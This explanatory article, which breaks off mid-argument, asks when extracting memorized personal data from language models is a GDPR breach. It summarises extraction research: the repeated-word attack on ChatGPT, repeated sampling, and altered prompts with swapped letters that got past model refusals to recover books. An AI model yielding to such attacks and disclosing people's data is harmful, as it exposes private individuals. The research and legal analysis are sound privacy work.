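# When extracting memorized personal data from an AI model counts as a legal breach

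## What memorization, extraction and a legal breach are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reproduce pieces of the text they learned from, including personal data such as an email address, a phone number or a line from a medical file. Researchers look for such leaks by attacking models, and a successful attack can give them a stranger's data. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation that suffers a "personal data breach" may have to tell a regulator, normally within 72 hours, and sometimes the people affected. Whether an attack on a model counts as such a breach depends partly on how models retain text and partly on how the law defines the term.

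### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, where the most likely next token after "once upon a" is "time". The probabilities come from training, in which a developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors in predicting the next token.

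Much of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar or the usual shape of a business letter. But a model can also predict a passage well by encoding it more or less whole. Memorization means that a model retains training text or facts in a way that lets someone recover them from it. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), measured memorization rises with rare or unique sequences, duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts. Rarity and duplication often go together. A person's email signature, for example, is unlike any other text on the web but may appear under hundreds of messages to a public mailing list. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe's data protection committee, cites an earlier finding that models generate a sequence seen ten times in training about 1,000 times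 as often as a sequence seen once. Repetition is a weaker guide after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the frequency of personal details was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model memorized them.

A model can memorize a passage that nobody could realistically extract. The probability that it generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a passage with p = 0.001 has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 attempts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*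 (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in which a sequence with a probability of 10^-21 could count as memorized, because comparable text from outside the training set scored lower. A 95% chance of producing that sequence would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand queries a second is almost seven times the age of the universe. The paper therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for memorized text that someone could obtain within a realistic number of queries.

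### Regurgitation, extraction and membership inference

A model regurgitates training data when it outputs that data, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sample invoice, and the phone number on it belongs to a real plumber whose invoice was in the training data. The user wanted a made-up number and doesn't know this one is real.

Training-data extraction means recovering memorized training data from a model by querying it or examining its parameters. Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a 2023 attack in which researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and began to output training text, including a real person's email signature with contact details. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" only for recovery by deliberate prompting, and call recovery by any means "reconstruction".

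Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in its training set. A tester who already has a copy of someone's loan application can compare how well a bank's model predicts its wording with how well it predicts similar applications that the bank never received. If the model predicts the real application much better, the bank probably trained on it. The tester learns only about the record's likely presence in the training set and gets no new text. Some versions train a second model to make the judgement, as *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) explains, though attacks that require many extra models are impractical against large language models.

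Extracting a record also proves membership, meaning that the record was in the training set, since a model cannot memorize data it was not trained on. But a record can be in the training set and never be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) adds that reliable membership inference on large language models is extremely hard, while extraction is fairly straightforward.

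Copyright lawyers have already argued over whether copying happens during training or prompting. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over reproduced articles, OpenAI blamed manipulative prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's case by observing that anyone who measures a toothpick in the right way can find the day's *Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that memorization happens during training, before any user types a prompt, and that regurgitation is only a symptom of it. Evidence from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues supports this reply. A toothpick yields any text as readily as any other, but they found that a model can be many orders of magnitude more likely to produce text it has memorized in extractable form than comparable text it never saw. For personal data, the answer affects whether the breach could occur when the model outputs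 a phone number or earlier, when somebody hands over a model that already contains it.

A correct output does not prove that a model memorized anything. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the simple example of a prompt that says "Repeat after me" and then supplies the opening line of a Harry Potter book. A good chatbot will copy the line whether or not it has seen it before. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because a shorter match may only show that the text was predictable. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested an open model on Wikipedia, it correctly completed ten-token endings from articles it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training set.

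This standard fits personal data badly because an email address or phone number is much shorter than 37 words. A model given a professor's name and university might guess the right address from the usual first-name-dot-surname pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) addresses this problem with a framework that controls for cues in the prompt. The professor may not care how the model produced the address, but a claim that the training set leaked depends on whether the model memorized the address or guessed it.

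### Who is involved

The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product, and may first fine-tune it on its own data. The tester, invited or not, probes the model for leaks. The data subject, a GDPR term, is the person whose data appear. One company can be both developer and deployer, but many more organisations can also be involved. Cooper and Grimmelmann count eight stages between the writing of the original text and the finished system, and a different organisation may handle each one.

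The model is also only one part of the product. Deployers can add filters that block certain prompts or strip certain outputs, so a number may be in the parameters but never reach a user. Anyone who downloads the parameters gets the model without those filters.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and has most of the duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital hires a software firm to fine-tune a model on its notes, the hospital will normally be the controller and the firm its processor. Disputes about who must report a leak often depend on who holds which role.

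### What the GDPR counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The United Kingdom's version of the law largely keeps the same breach rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, issues the standard guidance on applying the definition. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sort breaches by whether they harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Personal data that come out of a model raise a question of confidentiality.

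For a model, the definition divides into these questions:

- Are there personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, in the model or in its output?
- Was there a breach of security, a phrase that the GDPR does not define separately?
- Did someone without authority receive the data or gain access to them?

A personal data breach requires a failure of security that results in the disclosure of personal data. The words "leading to" in the definition establish this causal link. An intruder who steals source code containing no personal data has caused a security incident, but not a personal data breach. The EDPB also counts accidental disclosure, and its guidelines cover incidents that arise from an organisation's own internal processing as well as attacks from outside.

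Under Articles 33 and 34, whether a controller must report a breach depends on the risk it poses. The controller must notify its supervisory authority (the national regulator) without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If a high risk is likely, the controller must also tell the people concerned. A breach that meets neither threshold is still a breach, and the controller must keep a record of it.

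Parts of this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would also extend the deadline for notifying regulators to 96 hours and concentrate notification on higher-risk incidents. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition instead. The Parliament had not yet settled its position. Until the institutions agree, the current text applies.

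### A breach is different from an infringement

An infringement is any violation of the GDPR, and it can happen without a breach. A company that collects forum posts with no legal basis, trains a model on them and keeps the model on a locked server has broken the law, but no outsider has obtained anything. Barberá and Popa-Fabre list regurgitation and training on personal data without a legal basis as separate risks. They also describe a chatbot that linked a German journalist to crimes he had only reported on, because his name often appeared beside them in the press. Such an output may well violate the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but it does not disclose a criminal record, because the journalist had none of the kind described.

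A breach can also occur without any earlier infringement. The law requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security, so a careful controller may still suffer a leak. Failing to give a required notice of that leak is itself an infringement, with a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. The EDPB treats missing notice and inadequate security as separate infringements, and a regulator can punish both. Only a breach starts the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator. A person whose posts a developer used unlawfully can complain to a regulator, but the breach rules don't require the developer to report that use.

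### Four test cases

The following cases differ in the facts most likely to matter: how private the data were, whether the tester extracted any text, and whether the tester accessed anyone else's computer.

1. **The professor's email address.** A developer trains a chatbot on text from the public web. In answer to a user, the chatbot outputs the email address of a professor, who had posted it on a university page. Email addresses are the kind of personal information that models most often repeat exactly, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026).

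2. **The patient's record.** A hospital fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes so that staff can use it to draft summaries. The model outputs part of a real patient's record to someone who has no role in that patient's care.

3. **The HIV clinic.** A clinic trains a model on the records of its patients. A tester who already knows a certain person's name and some details about them runs a membership inference attack and concludes that this person's record was in the training set. The model outputs none of the record, but everyone in the training set was a patient of the clinic.

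4. **The private phone number.** A developer publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. A tester runs it on a home computer and extracts the phone number of a private individual, who never meant it to be public. The developer has no record of the tester's queries and learns of the result only if the tester reports it.

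## What researchers have recovered from trained models

Researchers were extracting personal data from language models before ChatGPT existed. Their results matter for the test cases because a regulator would hardly be concerned about a leak that nobody could produce in practice. But the published percentages are easy to misread because some are based on outputs and others on training passages. One popular figure also depends on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of unread outputs contained no memorized text.

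### GPT-2 and the figure of 0.1%

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons. The model was public and its training text came from the open web, so the attack would expose little that was secret.

The researchers first had the model generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. In one batch, the model started without a prompt. In another, they made its first few token choices more random to get more varied text. In the third, they started each passage with a few words from the web.

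The researchers then ranked the passages by how likely each was to be memorized. A high probability alone was a poor guide, because a model also assigns a high probability to trivial text such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Most of their six rankings therefore compared GPT-2's predictions with a second measure. One used zlib, a file-compression program. A passage that zlib can't shrink much but GPT-2 predicts easily was probably in GPT-2's training data.

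The researchers took 100 high-ranking passages from each of the 18 combinations of three batches and six rankings. They searched for the passages on Google and had GPT-2's developers check all 1,800 against the training set. They confirmed 604, about a third, as memorized. The best combination, web openings ranked with zlib, produced 67 memorized passages out of 100. Most of the memorized text was harmless, such as news, error logs and software licences. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news and 32 held contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. (A passage could fall into both groups.) One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

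*LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, uses these results to argue that memorization is rare. It divides the 604 confirmed passages by the 600,000 generated and reports "about a 0.1% rate". Carlini and colleagues give the same percentage, but they call it an extremely loose lower bound because they inspected only 1,800 outputs. The 0.1% rate would be accurate only if none of the other 598,200 contained memorized text. The one-third rate among the inspected outputs isn't GPT-2's general rate either, because the researchers picked the ones that looked most suspicious. The experiment shows that at least 0.1% of the outputs contained memorized text, but the true share is unknown.

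Even if the true rate is 0.1%, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would output memorized text in a thousand of them, though most of that text might be software licences.

ICLE also cites recent evaluations in which leading models correctly continued about 1–4% of test passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of the memorized share of training sequences range from 0.1% to 10%, and warns that these are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction methods. An average is of little use in assessing the case of a person whose details were memorized.

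The brief's better argument is that models are unlikely to reproduce details about private individuals unless many websites repeat them. Repetition does matter, but it can all occur within one document. Carlini and colleagues recovered the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in a single training document. They also recovered random strings that each appeared at least ten times, all in one document. A private phone number at the bottom of every post in one long forum thread could be at similar risk.

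### What $200 bought from ChatGPT

Checking outputs by hand had limited the GPT-2 study. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the checking in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They searched a model's training set if its developer had published it. For other models, they built a nine-terabyte collection of web text and counted any exact match of at least 50 tokens.

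The researchers generated a billion tokens from most of the models they tested. Depending on the model, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to memorized passages, a range that ICLE also cites as evidence of rarity. Yet each model's output contained between about 39,000 and 2.9 million different memorized sequences. GPT-2's contained more than 165,000. That count isn't directly comparable with the first study's 604, because one long passage can contain many 50-token sequences and the new test generated more text, but it confirms that the first study missed a great deal.

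ChatGPT at first seemed much safer, because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced matched the web collection when the researchers used ordinary prompts. Its developer had trained it further to behave as a helpful assistant, which kept it from simply continuing web text. The researchers got around this training with the repeated-word attack that Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe, and recovered more than 10,000 different training passages for $200 in fees.

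Researchers searched 15,000 outputs for details such as names, phone numbers and birthdays, then looked these up in the web collection. Of the outputs tested, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained details that were also in the web collection, though some of these people may have published their details on purpose. Both figures come from a model under attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would see a stranger's data.

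The automated check also missed leaks. It found matches for 70 of 494 outputs in the researchers' own collection, while they found matches for 150 by searching Google by hand.

The researchers also took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT the beginning of each. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, while a related OpenAI model with less chat training did so 75% of the time. A developer who audited only the finished chatbot in the usual way would have concluded that it had memorized very little. The attack worked on ChatGPT but on no other production model the team tried, so it is a poor general test for leaks.

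### Why the number of attempts matters

Most tests of memorization give a model one attempt. The tester supplies the start of a training passage, and the software always picks the most probable next token, so repeating the test gives the same answer. Commercial chatbots usually pick at random from several likely tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that a single attempt can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. The standard test, which takes the most likely token at each step, matched the first 36 tokens but recorded a failure because the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2%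 chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly on each query.

Each query therefore fails with probability 0.838, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives these results:

- after 6 queries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.838^6, or about 65%
- after 10 queries, it is about 83%
- after 17 queries, it is about 95%

If each query has a 0.162 chance of success, extraction takes about six queries on average (1/0.162). An attacker who wants a credit card number or phone number can often check each candidate by other means, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may be enough.

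Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose staff emails are often used as training data. The standard test extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated queries raised the maximum to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

To check whether the model could have guessed the right text after enough attempts, the researchers ran the same test on emails outside the training set. They counted an email if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing its text within 500,000 queries. Of the training emails, 4.4% met this threshold, compared with 0.3% of the others, so lucky guesses explain little of the result.

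A strict limit on queries can favour the developer. When fewer than ten attempts were allowed and success had to be nearly certain, the extraction rate for the smaller model fell close to zero, below the standard test's 1.3%. A claim that someone can extract a phone number therefore means little unless it states how many queries were allowed.

Recovery also depends on what the attacker already knows. Hayes and colleagues supplied the text that came just before each target, which a stranger usually won't have. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) found that prompts of this kind recovered more of the email addresses, phone numbers and URLs in public training data than prompts that gave only a person's name. Collecting whatever personal data a model produces is easier than extracting the data of one chosen person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports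 that 5,000 prompts consisting of a blank email header drew an average of 374 different real Enron addresses from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

### Results on newer commercial models

The best recent evidence on commercial models comes from books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. For the other two, the researchers had to send altered versions of the instruction, with swapped letters or shuffled words, until one got past the model's refusals. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

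| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models by overall risk. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, in the study's control test, none of the models could continue a novel published after their training had ended.

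The study weakens ICLE's claim that narrative prose rarely reappears word for word, at least for famous novels. It is less informative about personal data, because a bestseller may appear online in many copies and extracts, while a private phone number may appear only once. But the finding that refusals and filters did not reliably stop extraction also applies to personal data.

The researchers ran these tests in August and September 2025, and developers have since released newer models. ICLE argues that newer generations often copy less than older ones. That may be true, but the ChatGPT experiment shows that a model can score well on a copying test while still holding the text. None of these experiments measures how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 reveal personal data. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) audits what eight models associate with a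 person's name, which is closer to ordinary users' concerns, but a correct association may still be a guess, like the professor's address.

### Fine-tuned models and patient records

The hospital in the second test case fine-tunes a model on its own notes, so results from web-trained chatbots may not apply. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* covers a similar situation, in which models learned tasks such as classifying records or planning follow-up care. Names and other details appeared in the input but never in the answer the model had to give, yet the models could still memorize those details. Compared with the original models, the fine-tuned models leaked more on synthetic data but less on a small pathology dataset.

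*Decomposed Trust* (2025) also found mixed results. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 leaked much less training data than the base versions, but further fine-tuning for particular tasks had no consistent effect and sometimes increased leakage. A hospital therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model will overwrite what it had already memorized.

Some medical models learn from sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, rather than prose, and predict the next event. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested one such model trained on electronic health records (EHRs) at three stages of its training. The model predicted a patient's history better when given more of the record, but it did almost as well for patients outside the training set, so it was probably relying on general medical patterns. Prompts unique to one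 patient's history did not make it disclose depression more often than in the comparison.

The same audit then tested canaries, random items that researchers plant in training data. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may correctly predict insulin for a patient with diabetes without remembering that patient, but it can't work out a random label from medical knowledge. The audit assigned random labels to patients and found weak retention of them across the group as a whole. It found no evidence that its attacks could reliably reconstruct an individual's record.

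This is reassuring for that model, though a larger model or a longer training run could give a different result. Attackers may also have more information to start with. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies of clinical language models mostly assume an attacker who already has part of a patient's note. A former employee might have that, but a random user of the hospital's system probably wouldn't. The paper also separates text that reveals something about a patient from standard phrases that appear in thousands of notes, such as "no known allergies", which a model can reproduce from its training data without exposing anyone.

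### What increases memorization, and what reduces it

Tests on GPT-2 show how repetition and model size both affect memorization. One document in its training set listed Reddit links, some repeatedly. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times but missed three that appeared between 8 and 17 times. Given the same prompts, the smallest version reproduced none.

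Developers also create repetition when they train a model on the same text several times. Nasr and colleagues found that they could extract more of the training data from such models, and suspected this was one reason ChatGPT leaked so much. Language may also matter. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that, within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less training text.

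Developers can reduce repetition through deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. ICLE says this can reduce verbatim memorization by a factor of ten. Nasr and colleagues found a far smaller effect when they compared Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. Their estimate of the total extractable text fell by about 5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to coarse deduplication. If a developer removes only duplicate documents, an email signature that appears under hundreds of different messages will remain. Ntumba's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* describes research at Imperial College London that also found that removing exact duplicates does not reliably prevent memorization of sensitive information.

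Developers can also filter out personal data before training. Phone numbers and email addresses are easier to filter because they have recognisable formats, but a sentence about someone's illness does not, and Carlini and colleagues expect any filter to miss some private data. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, many training sets come without documentation of the personal information they contain, so outsiders can't easily tell how well a filter worked.

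To train a model with differential privacy, the developer limits how much each record can change the model and adds random noise. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same phone number appears in ten records, the limit becomes e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

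A hospital can reduce this problem by treating all of a patient's notes as one record. Carlini and colleagues point out that this is much harder with web text, where nobody has labelled which pages concern the same person. Differential privacy also tends to slow training and make models less accurate. Its practical effect can be unpredictable in small datasets. In the pathology data from the fine-tuning study, for example, it could increase extraction.

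### Memorized, invented or looked up

A phone number in a chatbot's answer may not come from training. The model may have made up a plausible number or copied one from a document the user uploaded. Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so the number may come from a page published after training. A tester can rule out some of these explanations by turning off web search and checking whether the number appears in the training data.

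The prompt itself can produce a match, as with "Repeat after me". Cooper and colleagues found that a method for getting a model to produce a famous hockey quotation also worked on a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, made long after the model's training had ended.

Real data can also end up in a false statement. In one output, GPT-2 described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. The murder and the name both came from its training data, but the connection between them was false. ICLE is right that an invented claim about someone doesn't show that a model memorized their data, but an output like this one contains both memorized data and an invention.

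Recent complaints about chatbots are hard to classify because the source of the disclosed data is often uncertain. Gizmodo (2026) reported that a software developer in Israel began to receive customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. The article presented training data as the assumed source but did not establish this. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. Two chatbots had given out his number, so it is unlikely that they invented it at random. But both models could have trained on the same page or found the same mistaken listing through a web search.

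## Whether a trained model contains personal data

In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards asked whether a trained model could itself be personal data. They argued that data protection law could cover some models, because attacks can recover information about the people in the training set. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) explains that the 2018 paper likened the data in a model to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Replacing names with codes alone does not make data anonymous, because someone may still be able to link the codes to the names.

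Whether a model contains personal data matters most when nobody has prompted it. If a thief copies a model that contains personal data from a developer's server, the thief now has that data, and the developer may have a breach to report. If the model contains none, the developer has lost no personal data. Outputs are a separate issue, because a phone number on a user's screen can be personal data even if the model made it up from fragments and it happens to match a real person's number.

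### Means reasonably likely to be used

Information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on which methods the controller or an outsider would be "reasonably likely" to use to find out who that person is. Relevant factors include the cost, the time and the technology available.

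The EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea in *Breyer* (2016), a case about German government websites that kept their visitors' IP addresses. The government couldn't identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address could be personal data for the government if the government had a legal way to get the provider's help. The Court excluded means of identification that are illegal or that require a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, so that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. Neither the Court nor anyone since has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

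To identify someone from a model, a person needs the means to extract the information and to work out whom it concerns. A full name beside a phone number makes the second step easy. A line about a drug dose, with no name or date, may identify nobody, even if the model copied it exactly from a patient's notes.

### The case that models store no personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's state regulators, published a discussion paper called *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It concludes that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one is not "processing" under the GDPR. The law would still cover the training, the prompts and the outputs. But this position favours developers, because people could not demand that a developer erase their data from the model itself, and a company could lawfully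 use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully.

The argument is that a model holds text fragments called tokens, such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", rather than the name "Mia Müller". The model also holds numbers that make "ller" more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("Mühe" is German for "effort"). According to the commissioner, those numbers describe the German language and not any particular Mia Müller.

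That is true of each fragment, but a model does more than store fragments. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, compares a model to a scanned CV. Nobody can read the CV in the file's raw numbers, but image software can display it, so the file contains it. Nolte and colleagues make the same point about MP3s and PDFs. The commissioner rejects a related comparison with encrypted files, because a key restores the whole file, while nothing restores a model's whole training set. But recovering one patient's record is enough to harm that patient.

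The commissioner's better argument is that links between tokens are not information that "relates to" a person. Earlier rulings dealt with items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that person owns. The commissioner argues that links between tokens do neither, so there is no need to ask whether anyone could use them to identify a person. The EU Court had not ruled on language models when the paper appeared.

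Yet some links in a model do concern a specific person. VISCHER notes that GPT-4o gives Donald Trump's date of birth when asked. Nolte and colleagues reject the Danish regulator's comparison of models to statistical reports, which contain only aggregate findings, because nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name. They also used an editing tool on GPT-J, an open model, to change its answer about the US president's surname from "Trump" to "Macron". The model gave the new answer to the original prompt but the old one to a reworded prompt, so the fact was in the parameters and hard to remove. These examples refute the claim that no model contains personal data. They are much weaker evidence about private individuals, because any large web dataset mentions presidents thousands of times.

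In the last step of the argument about storage, Hamburg's commissioner accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data but doubts that extraction attacks count as reasonable means. The attacks require expertise and money, the attacker needs the training set to check the results, and deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might break German law.

The experiments refute most of the factual claim. Carlini and colleagues extracted contact details from GPT-2, which had not been fine-tuned, and Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200. Researchers need the training set to prove that a phone number came from it, but a stalker can check the number by calling it. The legal claim is harder to dismiss. An attack that bypasses a hosted chatbot's safeguards might be unlawful, and *Breyer* excludes unlawful means of identifying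 someone. However, someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no safeguards to bypass.

Industry still uses this argument. BVDW (2025), a German digital business association, told the federal regulator that outputs are new, synthetic content rather than exact reproductions of training data. That is true of most outputs, but not of those that reproduce memorized personal data.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

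The EDPB took up the question at the request of Ireland's regulator, which asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer is no. The opinion first sets aside models designed to give out data about people in the training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. These can never be anonymous. For all other models, it reasons as follows:

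1. Training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, even if the developer never intended this.
2. Information can relate to a person however someone has encoded it, and even if it comes out inaccurate.
3. If someone can obtain that information with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from it must therefore be insignificant, including by methods that give only probable results. The likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not", must also be insignificant. The quoted words cover accidental disclosure, which the Hamburg paper largely leaves out. For example, a user might ask for a sample invoice and get a real plumber's number.

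Both conditions must hold for every person in the training set, so a low average risk is not enough. A model trained on the records of 10,000 patients might have a 16% chance per query of reproducing one patient's record and no chance of reproducing anyone else's. The average risk per patient would be 0.0016% per query, but the risk to that one patient would be far from insignificant, so the model would fail the test.

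The opinion treats unique or precise records as riskier than aggregated ones. It also says that a model only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which strangers can attack in unforeseen ways. But a developer can't rely only on filters, because the EDPB tells regulators to also consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure of the model.

The developer has to document why it considers the model anonymous. If the regulator can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make it so, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

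Critics disagree about how strict the opinion is. If it is possible to single out a person, link records or infer information, the model needs a thorough evaluation of the risk, but it can still pass if the risk is insignificant. Nolte and colleagues overstate the opinion when they read it as requiring all three to be impossible. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted argues that no model trained on most of the web could realistically pass, because developers can't remove all personal data from so much text, and failing to protect 0.01% of the people in it would expose half a million. He is more hopeful about data added in fine-tuning, which a developer can anonymise or protect with differential privacy.

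The EDPB expects regulators to take "utmost account" of the opinion. Courts can still disagree with it.

### If the model itself is personal data

Nolte and colleagues take the EDPB's reasoning further. If a model has memorized personal data that someone can extract by reasonable means, they treat the model itself as personal data. Uploading, downloading, storing or fine-tuning it then counts as processing, and each needs a legal basis. A university researcher who shares a model on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, could be a controller, with all the duties that involves.

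VISCHER objects that this would turn anyone with a model on their computer into a controller, including people who don't know it is there. Nolte and colleagues accept that the consequences are difficult, but reply that a law still applies even when it is hard to apply. They are right about that, but their conclusion is broader than their evidence. A hard drive with one patient's letter on it contains personal data, but not every file on it concerns the patient. For breach law, it is enough that the drive contains the letter, because whoever steals the drive also gets the letter.

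German regulators have not settled on one position either. In July 2025, the federal commissioner (BfDI) opened a public consultation on memorized data. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia) reports that the BfDI already considered complete anonymisation of models "generally not reliably possible". The following January, two BfDI staff members presented the results in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026). They had evaluated 30 responses, more than half from business.

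One-sixth of the opinions held that language models are never anonymous, and one-sixth that they always are. Public bodies were among those taking each position. The other two-thirds favoured deciding case by case, based on the risk. Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction, which 37% considered real or high and 27% considered low. 76% thought that developers should handle requests for access or deletion through measures around the model, such as output filters, rather than by changing the model itself.

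The exercise collected views and was not binding, but it showed little support for Hamburg's position. As Bortnikov and Gosten note, that position contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

### The relative view and *EDPS v SRB*

VISCHER takes a relative view and rejects both general answers. It argues that the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another. Rosenthal bases this on *Breyer* and on a 2023 ruling about vehicle identification numbers, in which the EU Court asked whether the party holding a number reasonably had the means to link it to a person. He treats the prompt as one of those means, because a model reveals information only in response to a prompt.

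His test has three steps:

1. Find out who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs.
2. Ask whether these people are reasonably likely to write prompts that bring out personal data not already in the prompt, and to be able to identify the person concerned. Their interest in doing so counts as well as their ability.
3. Repeat the question with different wording and different randomness settings. If the answer stays the same, the model probably contains it. If it changes, the model is probably guessing.

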